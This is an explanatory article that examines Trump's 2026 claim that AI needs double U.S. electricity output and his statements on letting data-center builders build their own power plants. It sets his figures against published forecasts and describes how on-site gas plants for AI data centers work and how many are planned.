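# Trump's statement that companies building AI facilities may build their own power plants

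## What did Trump tell Fox Business in February 2026?

On February 10, 2026, President Donald Trump told Fox Business in a television interview that artificial intelligence needs enormous amounts of electricity, and that he was letting companies that build large facilities build their own power plants to run them. These facilities are mainly data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of computers. Those that train and run AI can draw as much power as a city. A data center ordinarily buys its electricity from a utility, the company that delivers power in an area at regulated rates. Under the arrangement Trump described, the power plant belongs to the project and serves it directly. Two weeks later, in the State of the Union address, he called the same idea a mandate, according to Business News Orange County's *Trump wants Big Tech to build its own power plants* (2026).

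Trump spoke to Larry Kudlow, a Fox Business host who headed the National Economic Council, the White House office for economic policy, from 2018 to 2021. The network aired a clip on Monday, February 9, and scheduled the full interview for the next day, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. Most of the interview was about money, and Fox Business' written account, *Trump to Kudlow*, covers interest rates, the Federal Reserve and a tariff dispute with Switzerland but doesn't mention electricity.

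There are two written records of Trump's remarks on electricity. IANS, an Indian news agency, quoted them at some length in a wire report that The Morung Express ran as *AI needs massive power surge, says Trump*. Rebecca Grant quoted part of them in *On AI, “We’re Leading China By A Lot” Says Trump*, written for the Lexington Institute, a defense-minded think tank near Washington. Her quotations nearly match IANS's on how much power AI needs and on selling the surplus. Only IANS reports the remarks about permission, utilities and fuels, though Trump had said very similar things before and repeated some of them afterwards.

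### The claims, one at a time

Trump told Kudlow that AI needs "more electricity than the entire country produces right now by double." This could mean that AI alone needs twice what all American power plants now generate, so the country would have to triple its output, or that national output has to double, with AI taking the new half. He has used wording that fits each reading. In January 2025 he said "we need double the energy we currently have" for AI to grow as big as he wanted, which fits a doubling of the total (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks to the World Economic Forum and a Question-and-Answer Session*, 2025). A year later he spoke of "more than double the energy currently in the country" and said this was just for the AI plants, according to the official transcript, GovInfo's *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the World Economic Forum* (2026). He also switches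 between "energy" and "electricity," though energy also includes gasoline and heating fuel. The Fox Business version is the easiest to test because it names electricity and compares it with what the country produces. Taken plainly, it means that AI alone needs twice the country's current output.

He then said that rebuilding the national grid overnight is impossible. IANS paraphrased this remark, so the word "overnight" may be the agency's. The claim is hard to dispute, and it is the basis for the rest of his argument, because if the public grid cannot grow fast enough, the power has to come from somewhere else.

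Trump then said the sentence that made the news: "I'm letting everybody that builds a plant build their own electric plant." The second "plant" is a power station. By the first, he almost certainly meant a data center, because he was responding to a problem he had just attributed to AI and he habitually calls data centers "AI plants." Read literally, the offer also covers other large facilities, such as steel mills and car factories, and Trump did talk about factory construction elsewhere in the interview. "Letting" implies that companies needed permission to do this and that a president could give it.

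Trump added that the companies are "gonna become like a utility." At the Environmental Protection Agency in July 2026, he told companies they were becoming "a utility like Con Edison in New York," according to the Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026) of the event. The comparison is fair about size, since some of the planned plants would rival a utility's own, but it describes the business loosely. Con Edison has millions of customers, a duty to serve everyone in its territory, and rates that state regulators approve, none of which applies to a company that generates power only for its own computers.

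It would come a little closer to being one if it sold power to others, and Trump said it would: "Anything they have left over, they'll sell it into the grid." That requires a physical connection to the grid and a buyer, and a private power plant does not automatically have either.

Trump said that some of the plants are nuclear, some oil and gas, and some "coal as a backup." He had explained the backup in January 2025, when he said that coal stored beside a gas-fired plant would keep it running if somebody blew up the gas pipeline or it failed. He said this would not cost much more. But a gas turbine cannot burn solid coal, so the backup would also need a boiler and a steam turbine.

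### How power reaches a data center

Electricity from an ordinary power plant first enters the transmission system, the high-voltage lines that carry it over long distances. Substations closer to the customers lower the voltage, and thinner local lines take the power to houses and shops. A large data center usually skips the local lines and takes high-voltage power through its own substation. A meter at the edge of the property measures how much electricity the customer uses, and the utility sends a bill. The grid consists of the power plants and wires on the utility's side of that meter, along with the control rooms that keep supply equal to demand from second to second. The United States has three large grids, in the east, the west and most of Texas, with only weak links between them. In much of the country, a regional grid operator, which usually covers several states, runs the transmission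 system and the power market.

A company that wants to plug a very large data center into this system can wait years. The utility has to study whether its lines and transformers could carry the extra load on the worst day of the year with a piece of equipment out of service. Often they couldn't, so someone must build a substation, order large transformers from manufacturers with long backlogs, and sometimes put up a new transmission line, which needs a route, land and permits and can take most of a decade. The region also needs enough power plants to serve the new customer. Other applicants are in the queue too, and some of their requests are speculative, because developers often ask for power in several places for a project they will build in only one. When applicants drop out, the engineers may have to redo their studies.

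A data center can be built in a year or two, and generators on the site let it start running before the utility is ready to supply it. This gives companies a commercial reason to make their own power, whatever a president says about it.

Which of Trump's claims can be true of a project depends on the type of private power supply it uses. A behind-the-meter plant is on the customer's side of the utility meter and serves that customer directly, but the site may still have a grid connection for emergencies or the rest of its needs. In the summer of 2024, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ran gas turbines at its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, while it waited for a larger supply from the local utility.

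An islanded plant has no connection to the public grid. Crusoe, which later moved into AI campuses, started out this way in the late 2010s by putting containers of computers beside remote oil wells and running them on gas that the drillers would otherwise have burned off. An islanded site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it has no grid power to fall back on when a generator breaks down and no way to sell surplus power.

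A co-located load is a large customer that takes power over a direct wire from a plant connected to the grid. Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 2024 to get power this way. Co-location appeals to companies because the plant already exists, so they can get power sooner. But co-location by itself adds nothing to the region's supply, because the power the customer takes is no longer available to others.

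In August 2026, Trump said that data centers were not taking power from the grid because "they're making their own power plants." Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) reported that only some developers are building behind-the-meter plants and that others will draw on the grid.

### Where the idea came from

Trump has said repeatedly that having AI companies build their own power plants was his idea. He made the claim at least as early as January 23, 2025, three days after his second term began, when he spoke by video link to the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Patrick Pouyanné, the head of the French energy company TotalEnergies, had asked about exports of liquefied natural gas, and Trump turned to AI in his answer. He said he would use emergency powers to approve power plants without years of waiting, and that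 he had told the companies to put a generating plant "right next to your plant as a separate building, connected." He called this "largely my idea, because nobody thought this was possible."

In that first version, the companies would not need the grid. Trump said it was old and "could be taken out," which would leave them without electricity. He also said they would not "have to worry about a utility." He was describing something close to an islanded plant, which has no connection to the grid, and part of his reason was security. When he spoke to Kudlow a year later, he said the same companies would resemble utilities and sell their surplus power into the grid, which an islanded plant cannot do.

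Trump had already mentioned surplus power in December 2025, in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. He was replying to a *Wall Street Journal* report that China has 3.75 terawatts of generating capacity, more than twice the American figure, which the newspaper called a Chinese advantage in AI. *Trump says every AI plant being built in US will be self-sustaining* (Schemmel, 2025) covered the post for Fox News. Trump wrote that every AI plant under construction in the United States "is building its own Electric Generating Facilities," with any excess going to the grid and approvals arriving within weeks. This is a much stronger claim than the one he made to Kudlow. A single current project that relies on its utility would refute "every," whereas "letting" companies build power plants would still be accurate if most of them declined.

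Trump gave his fullest account in person at Davos on January 21, 2026, less than three weeks before the Fox Business interview. He said President Xi of China respected American progress in AI, partly because "I've allowed these big companies" to build their own electric capacity. According to Trump, the technology companies had told him that they could not get enough energy and that the grid was old. He said he then "came up with the idea" of having them build their own generating plants, telling them they were brilliant and had a lot of money. By his account, they thought he was joking and came back two weeks later without a plant, and he promised them approvals within two weeks, or three for nuclear. He added that most of them were choosing oil and gas, and a few coal.

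The transcripts disagree about who said "We have an old grid system." The official text attributes the line to the companies, while the version in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026), which the Forum made with AI and then edited, attributes it to Trump. If the official text is right, then even by Trump's own account the companies told him about the problem and he proposed the solution.

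The promised speed immediately drew doubts, especially for nuclear plants. In *Trump's AI deal for Silicon Valley*, published in *Fortune*, Roytburg (2026) noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, has historically taken four to five years to grant approvals. Small modular reactors, a newer, more compact type, might be approved in under two years, but Roytburg found little basis for expecting approval in anything near three weeks.

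The dates suggest that the idea did not start with Trump. Paper mills and oil refineries have made their own electricity for generations, often because they also need the steam. Among AI companies, xAI had turbines running in Memphis about half a year before the video address of January 2025, and Amazon's Susquehanna purchase came even earlier, while Joe Biden was president. Trump may well have pressed the idea on executives who had not considered it, and his support may have encouraged more of them to try. By late February 2026, the research firm Cleanview had counted 46 American data centers with plans for on-site power plants, Business News Orange County reported. That figure doesn't show how much credit Trump deserves, since some of those plans may have followed his first remarks.

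## Does AI need twice the electricity the United States produces?

AI does not need twice the electricity the United States produces. American power plants produced 4,425 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the November edition of the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which keeps the federal government's energy statistics. All the country's data centers, including the many that do no AI work, used about 5% of that. The main forecasts published in 2026 put their share of American electricity at 9% to 17% in 2030 and at about 20% at most in 2035. Trump's claim to Kudlow would mean that AI alone needs 200% of today's output.

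Trump used the figure again at the Environmental Protection Agency on July 23, 2026, when he told companies they would need "double the electricity that we have right now, maybe even more than that," according to Kaloi's *Trump Pushes ‘Absolutely Incredible’ Data Centers Across US* (2026), a report for the news site Mediaite. He added that nobody had ever explained to him why data centers need so much.

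### The arithmetic

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of electricity use, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the total used over time. One gigawatt drawn for all 8,760 hours of a year is 8.76 TWh. Double the 2025 U.S. output is 8,850 TWh, so AI would have to draw about 1,010 GW continuously for a year.

The most detailed estimate of data centers' electricity use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in California. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity consumption, excluding cryptocurrency mining. The report estimates growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which works out to about 234 TWh and then 300 TWh. Trump's figure is nearly thirty times the 2026 estimate.

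AI accounts for only part of data center electricity use, because data centers also run websites, email, video and company records. AI uses an estimated 15% to 25% of data center electricity, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. That would be 29 to 48 TWh of the 2024 total, or roughly 1% of the country's electricity. The share is rising quickly. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of data center electricity in 2030, about 357 TWh, not counting the power that cools them.

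### Forecasts for 2028, 2030 and 2035

Forecasters start either from the computers that companies are expected to buy or from the buildings that developers plan to put up.

Smith and colleagues start with market researchers' figures for shipments of servers and AI chips. They work out how many machines will be switched on each year, multiply by the average power each draws, and add cooling and other overhead. This gives 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. Their range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh. The low end sets every uncertain number to its lowest plausible value, and the high end sets every one to its highest. They consider both extremes unlikely.

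EPRI bases its 2030 estimate on construction projects. The low case assumes that developers finish most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high case assumes they finish all the projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning. The estimate ranges from 380 to 790 TWh and, unlike the Berkeley estimate, includes cryptocurrency mining.

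The research firm BloombergNEF also tracks projects, but it reports the capacity of data centers rather than the energy they use. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, which is about 12% and 20% of American electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). The baseline in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, rises more slowly after 2030, from 10% of generation that year to 12% in 2035. Demand grows faster in the paper's high case.

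| Forecast | Starting point | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, February 2026 | Data center projects | 380–790 TWh (9–17%) | None |
| Rhodium Group, April 2026 | Assumed growth rates | 10%; high case 14% | 12%; high case 18% |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | Chip and server shipments | 649 TWh (11.8%); range 521–843 TWh (9.5–15.3%) | None |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | Data center projects | 118 GW of capacity (about 12%) | 194 GW of capacity (about 20%) |

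The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, uses a method close to Berkeley's. Smith and colleagues note that its 2025 projection for the United States, about 430 TWh in 2030, was lower than most. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, projects that data centers worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The 2030 total is little more than a tenth of the electricity Trump said AI needs.

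These forecasts count what companies will manage to build and power, while Trump was talking about what AI needs. A shortage of electricity holds the forecasts down, so they could understate that need. But BloombergNEF also worked out a scenario without that limit, using expected sales of AI chips. In that scenario, American data centers add 207 GW of AI capacity between 2023 and 2033. If all of it ran at full power all year, it would use about 1,800 TWh, a fifth of Trump's figure.

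### Why the forecasts differ

Nobody knows how many of the planned data centers will be built. Some are duplicates, and developers announce others before they have money, customers or power. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest American projects belong to companies that have never built a data center.

Even so, recent forecasts have tended to be too low. Utility Dive (2026) reported that installed capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had expected. The firm's forecast for 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026. These increases are a good reason to distrust any claim that growth must stop at 20%. But if the forecast rose by the same factor again, about 2.5, it would reach about 480 GW, less than half of the 1,010 GW that Trump's figure requires.

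Counting chips avoids counting buildings that may never exist, but chip numbers are also uncertain. Smith and colleagues found that forecasts of how many AI chips companies will buy in 2030 have fallen by as much as half, while forecasts of how much they will spend have risen, because the market is moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Makers of custom chips rarely publish how many they ship or where the chips go. The Berkeley estimate assumes that all custom chips go to the United States, but Google runs some of its own abroad, so this assumption probably makes the estimate too high.

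Forecasts of electricity use also depend on how hard the machines run. Most AI servers answer requests from users, and companies install enough of them for the busiest hours, so they are underused the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power from its power use when working and when idle, weighted by the time spent in each state. A server that works at full power 20% of the time and draws 20% of full power when idle averages 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36% of its maximum. If both assumptions are raised to 30%, the average becomes 51%. Using 30% for idle power and for the working time of servers that answer users raises the national forecast for 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh, with the same number of machines. There is little measured data to show which assumption is right.

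Efficiency is even harder to forecast. The electricity used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA, but generating video or having an AI system carry out a long series of steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. People also tend to use more computing as it gets cheaper. So far, growth in use has exceeded the savings.

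### Why a request for power is not consumption

Some of the very large numbers in the debate are requests to connect to the grid. By January 2026, large customers, mainly data centers, had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for more than 230 GW. The state's record demand from all customers was 85 GW.

Many of those projects will never be built, and those that are will use much less power than their developers requested. A company that requests 1 GW is asking for the right to draw up to that much. It wants room for equipment failures, maintenance and later expansion, and it fills the building with computers over several years. Smith and colleagues adopt an estimate that data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average, so a 1 GW connection means roughly 4.4 TWh a year instead of 8.76. Their forecast of 649 TWh in 2030 is an average draw of 74 GW, which would require 148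 GW of connections. In *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's brief on its forecast, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues likewise treat announced capacity as a sign of how much is in development, not as a forecast of peak demand.

The same confusion affects present-day figures. For 2025, S&P Global (2026) reported 64 GW of grid power supplied to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, while BloombergNEF counted 47 GW of installed capacity. The Berkeley estimate for that year implies an average draw of only about 27 GW. Multiplying the S&P figure by the hours in a year gives more than twice Berkeley's estimate of data centers' electricity use.

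### More generous readings

On the milder reading of Trump's words, national output would double and AI would need half of it, which is 4,425 TWh a year, or about 505 GW of continuous power. That is nearly seven times what Smith and colleagues expect all data centers to use in 2030, and more than five times the top of their range.

His claim would be more plausible if he meant that the country will one day need twice as much electricity for all purposes. EPRI projects that total American demand will grow 2% to 3.6% a year, depending on how many data centers companies build. Demand would double in 35 years at 2% and in about 20 at 3.6%, but this calculation extends the rates well past 2030, when EPRI's detailed forecast ends. Global electricity use will nearly double by 2050, according to *IEA Report*, Industrial Info Resources' December 2026 account of the agency's latest outlook.

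But AI would be only one cause of such a doubling. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Harnessing Large Load Growth* reports that in EPRI's medium case, electric cars use more electricity than data centers by 2036. A doubling over several decades also gives much less reason for emergency approvals than an immediate need would.

In Berkeley's central forecast, data center electricity use grows by about 21% a year in the late 2020s. If that pace continued after 2030, data centers would reach 8,850 TWh in about 2044. This is physically possible, and the IEA thinks growth after 2030 could exceed its central projection. But the 21% rate would have to last another fourteen years, and longer-range forecasts show growth slowing. BloombergNEF's capacity figures imply growth of about 10% a year between 2030 and 2035.

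### What the claim gets right

American electricity demand is growing faster than it did in recent years, and data centers are a major cause. Demand rose by only 0.8% a year between 2019 and 2024, according to EPRI, but by 2.1% in 2025. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects growth of nearly 2% a year to the end of the decade and attributes around half of the increase to data centers. Smith and colleagues attribute a third of the growth to data centers, because they compare their own estimate of data center demand with a higher forecast of demand from other users. In January, EIA (2026) predicted the strongest four-year growth since 2000 and named large computing centers as the main cause.

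The strain is also much worse in some places than in the country as a whole. In Virginia, data centers already use more than a quarter of the state's electricity, and EPRI expects them to use 41% to 59% by 2030. By 2035, they could use 34% of the electricity in PJM, the grid that covers the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, and 22% in ERCOT's part of Texas, Tom's Hardware reported. The EIA's September outlook mentioned a pause in connecting new data center projects to the Texas grid, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

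New supply is arriving too slowly to meet the demand that forecasters do expect. The country may need over 230 GW of new power plants within five years, but regulated utilities will probably add only about 93 GW, according to Bank of America figures cited by Utility Dive. The pace of grid connections is also a limit. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. Ten years at that pace would add 100 GW, but demand would have to grow by 147 GW to go from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 194 GW in 2035. The firm calculates that gas plants at the data centers would have to cover the shortfall, which it puts at 48 GW.

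## How does a data center run on its own power plant, and how many do?

A data center with its own power plant makes electricity from natural gas on or beside the site, usually with small turbines or piston engines, and uses batteries to handle sudden changes in demand. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 of these gas plants in the United States, totaling over 115 GW. Only 4.9 GW was operating and another 15.8 GW was under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), citing the research firm Cleanview. Companies are doing what Trump told Kudlow he was letting them do, but more than four-fifths of the capacity has only been announced or permitted.

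### From the pipeline to the computers

The gas usually comes by pipeline, and the plant needs a firm contract, which reserves room in the pipe for a set amount of gas each day. The pipeline company can cut off customers with interruptible contracts when the line is full. A site with no grid connection also needs a backup in case the pipeline fails, the role Trump gave to coal. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a report by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists several precautions, including a second pipeline, a store of liquefied natural gas, and generators that can burn another fuel.

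The site also needs a pipeline from the main gas line. Texas developers increasingly build their own, and one has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. In New Mexico, the pipeline for Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus, was due to enter service on August 15, 2026, but on that date it still had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect it to deliver its first gas in April or May 2027.

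Four kinds of machine can turn the gas into electricity. The largest is the heavy-duty turbine, which produces roughly 400 MW. In a combined-cycle plant, the turbine's hot exhaust boils water, and the steam drives a second turbine. A simple-cycle plant lets that heat escape, so it burns more gas for the same electricity. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for power generation. They produce 30 to 115 MW each and can increase their output within minutes. Piston engines work like a truck's engine and range from 0.5 to 20 MW. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

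Developers mostly choose smaller generators over heavy-duty turbines. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview's mid-2026 survey of 59 data centers, found only one project that planned to use heavy-duty turbines on site. Smaller units are easier to get, and crews can install some of them in weeks, but a large campus needs many of them. At Stargate Frontier, an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the power company VoltaGrid is installing 620 piston engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 GW.

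None of these machines can easily follow an AI data center's demand by itself. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) explained that a site's demand can fall from full power to nearly idle in fractions of a second. At xAI's first Memphis data center, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft. The company responded by installing batteries, starting with 150 MW. A battery charges when demand drops and discharges when it jumps, so the generators can run at a steadier output. The plant for Meta's data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, will pair 350 MW of gas generation with 339 MW of batteries, which can run at full power for two hours.

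An ordinary data center also gets two less visible services from the grid. The heavy rotating machines in hundreds of power plants resist sudden changes in the frequency of the current, and they supply a surge of current during a short circuit, which trips the circuit breakers. An islanded site must provide both services itself. During a short circuit, turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal current, but batteries and fuel cells can supply only about 1.2 to 2 times, which may be too little to trip the breakers reliably. A site that depends on batteries or fuel cells may have to add synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that burn no fuel and only steady the system.

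Spare generators keep the power on when a machine fails. Engineers write N for the number of units needed to carry the load, so N+1 means one spare and N+2 means two. Spares are cheaper when units are small, because each spare has less power to replace. A site with twenty 20 MW units loses a twentieth of its power when one stops, while a site that relies on one 400 MW turbine loses all of it. Generators also stop for planned maintenance. A Caterpillar piston engine that runs 8,000 hours a year needs a partial overhaul after about two and a half years.

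Many developers want a private plant only until the grid connection arrives. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe installed gas turbines so that OpenAI could start large training runs before the site had its full connection. The turbines can later become the backup supply, replacing the usual diesel generators. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso will run off-grid for its first five years, and the local utility will then probably ask to connect it. Other developers plan to keep the private plant as the main supply and use the grid as backup. Holbrook and colleagues describe projects that expect to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time while off-grid, and to cut outages by about 90% once connected.

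### An example: a 1 GW campus

A campus with no grid connection that draws 1 GW around the clock, for computers and cooling together, would need 20 gas turbines of 50 MW each running at all times. The manufacturer ProEnergy makes turbines of this size from old Boeing 747 engines, and Crusoe plans to use 13 of them at a Texas campus for Google.

The number of spares needed depends on how often the units stop. Suppose each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. The campus would then be short of power for about 52 hours a year with four spares, about 11 hours with five, and about two hours with six. The American grid is available about 99.93% of the time on average, according to Holbrook and colleagues, which allows about six hours of outages a year. To do at least as well as the grid, the campus needs six spares, for a total of 26 units with a capacity of 1,300 MW, or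 30% more than it uses. The computing company Nebius has contracted for a similar margin, with 328 MW of fuel cells to be installed to get a guaranteed 250 MW or so.

The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that gas plants are typically offline for a third or more of the year. At that rate, only about 17 of the 26 units would be available on an average day. That rate is probably too high for a site with its own full-time mechanics, since owners of grid plants may accept long outages because other plants can cover for them.

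Holbrook and colleagues report that a Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough to run about 750 MW of piston engines. At the same rate, a 1 GW load would use 200 million cubic feet a day to produce 24,000 megawatt-hours, or about 8,300 cubic feet per megawatt-hour. That much gas contains about 8.6 million British thermal units (MMBtu), the unit that gas traders use, so each dollar on the price of an MMBtu adds about $8.60 to the fuel cost of a megawatt-hour. At an illustrative price of $4, fuel for the 1 GW load costs about $35 per megawatt-hour, or $830,000 a day. At $3, it costs about $26 per megawatt-hour. The 50 MW turbines would probably burn somewhat more gas than piston engines do.

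The plant costs more than the fuel. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of computers typically costs about $5 billion. That is somewhat high for this example because their site also needs power for cooling. Assuming a 15-year loan at 10% interest, repaying $5 billion takes about $660 million a year, or $75 per megawatt-hour. With gas at $4, the electricity costs roughly $110 per megawatt-hour before wages and repairs.

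### Cost and delivery time compared with a grid connection

Newsroom America reports that a private plant generally costs more than a grid connection. The gap has narrowed for the largest sites. A developer could once secure a gigawatt of grid power for a few million dollars because the grid had spare capacity. Holbrook and colleagues argue that this capacity is running out, so a new gigawatt of demand now requires a new gigawatt of power plants whether or not the data center joins the grid.

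Companies pay the extra cost to save time. Thomas found that a grid connection in northern Virginia can take as long as seven years, while xAI went from site work to running its first chips in Memphis in about four months. GE Vernova, a turbine manufacturer, says it can install one of its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days.

Thomas estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. His example is a five-year, $17.4 billion contract under which Microsoft rents 300 MW of computing from Nebius. At that rate, the added revenue covers the price of a $5 billion power plant if the plant lets the data center open about five months sooner. Holbrook and colleagues put the figure at 20 days, because they use the $100 billion a year that an AI company might earn by selling its models' answers from 1 GW of computers. Both calculations use revenue rather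 than profit, and the second relies on a model that SemiAnalysis sells to the industry. But even the lower revenue estimate is enough to explain why companies accept expensive electricity.

Building their own power plants doesn't always save developers time. The developers of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, are building 6.8 GW of their own generating capacity, and their sites are taking longer and costing more than competitors', according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

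A shortage of turbines is one reason for delays. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make about four-fifths of the largest and most efficient turbines, according to Thomas, and utilities want them too. Holbrook and colleagues report that the first open delivery slots are now past 2030. A company that orders a turbine today may wait about as long as it would for a grid connection, then spend a year or two installing it. Some buyers have placed orders without having a site, and a resale market has formed. In one public deal, the buyer paid 16% above the original price for an earlier slot, or 46% above with all costs included.

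Because of the backlog, developers are turning to manufacturers that rarely or never served data centers before. In their September 2026 report, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes the engines for Stargate Frontier, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW, or about $1 billion per gigawatt. A complete plant costs several times as much because it also needs spare units, batteries, transformers, switchgear and a lot of skilled labor.

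### Why nearly all of the plants use gas

Natural gas is the main fuel for these plants, although Trump listed nuclear power first when he described them to Kudlow. Thomas found that five manufacturers supply 94% of the capacity for which developers have permits or installed equipment, and all the turbines, engines and fuel cells they supply to these projects run on natural gas. Energy Central, summarizing Cleanview's February survey, gave a figure of 75% for fossil fuels. This lower figure probably also covers early plans, including promised nuclear and renewable power that nobody has started to build.

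New nuclear plants cannot supply much of this power soon because reactors take years to license and build. Fermi America, a Texas developer, has announced four large reactors totaling 4.5 GW, but they are years away from permits. The first 2 GW at its site will come entirely from gas. Meta has signed nuclear deals for its Prometheus campus in Ohio. One covers 2.1 GW from existing plants, which by itself adds nothing to the country's supply. Another involves new reactors that could start around 2030. The energy company Williams has been building 400 MW of gas generation for Meta nearby.

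Solar and wind power are quicker to build, but their output varies, and a site with no grid connection can't draw on the grid when output drops. Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and used electric-car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, with the grid as backup. Over a year, that rate would mean about 70 hours without power. A gigawatt version would need far more land and storage.

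### How many plants there are

Cleanview has published the most detailed counts, but the October total measures something different from the earlier ones.

| Cleanview count | What it covers | Total capacity | Operating | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 46 data centers | 56 GW | – | – |
| June 2026 | 59 data centers | About 90 GW | 2.0 GW | 1.1 GW |
| August 2026 | About 60 data centers | 97 GW | About 2 GW | – |
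| October 2026 | More than 100 gas plants | Over 115 GW | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW |

The February figures come from *Bypassing the Grid*, the first edition of Cleanview's survey. The August figures come from *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, an Agence France-Presse story published in Hürriyet Daily News. For the surveys, Cleanview's researchers read hundreds of permit applications, company filings and press releases. Air permits were especially useful because they often list the exact models and sizes of the machines. The researchers then used satellite images to check whether construction had begun.

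In October, Cleanview replaced its occasional surveys with a tracker that it updates daily. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, explained that the tracker lists every generating unit at each gas plant and the unit's status. One data center campus can have several plants, so a rise from about 60 data centers to more than 100 plants doesn't mean the number of projects nearly doubled. The capacity totals are easier to compare and show real growth, though the earlier surveys covered all on-site generation and the tracker covers only gas.

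The construction figures are the least comparable. Thomas wrote in October that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, but an increase from 1.1 GW to 15.8 GW is about fourteenfold. Different definitions of construction may explain part of the discrepancy. In June, the 1.1 GW covered only power plants, while projects where work had started on some part of the data center had 7.8 GW of planned generation, so a looser definition can raise the total without any new building.

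BloombergNEF separately found about 114 GW of planned on-site gas power in 115 projects worldwide in March 2026, almost 90% of them in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Cleanview had counted 56 GW a month earlier, and the foreign projects explain only a small part of the difference. But BloombergNEF found just 2 GW operating, the same as Cleanview did in June.

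Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis track 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers on site, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Unlike an announcement, an order commits money, but some of these buyers may still never build, since turbines can be resold.

In June, only four data centers in Cleanview's survey were running on their own plants. Two were xAI's sites around Memphis, which had three-quarters of the operating capacity. The others were Crusoe's site in Abilene and a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia. More have started since, including a Novva data center in West Jordan, Utah. Thomas describes Novva's plant as one of the largest in operation, but it got almost no press attention, so the counts may be missing other working plants too.

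### Why announced plants may not be built

Many projects have no customer. Developers need money for deposits on generators, but lenders want a customer's signature first, and customers want a credible delivery date, which depends on having ordered the generators. Fermi America's website describes its Texas project as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months because the company had no tenant, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Thomas warned in February that some projects are also duplicates, according to the American Public Power Association.

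A permit is weak evidence that a plant will go ahead. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in Texas whose developer paid a $900 fee and received an air permit within four weeks. The developer of the Texas campus with enough gas for 750 MW of engines has applied for a permit covering 5,230 MW, about seven times as much. It may sign more gas contracts, or it may have asked for more than it expects to build.

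Projects with customers can also stall. A Nebius data center in New Jersey, which will supply Microsoft, had trouble getting an air permit for its gas engines. Project Jupiter has faced delays to both its pipeline and its air permit. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported in July that local opposition and doubts about reliability have added to the problems. Skilled workers are also scarce. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers to fit their high-pressure steam equipment, and the country has only about 10,200.

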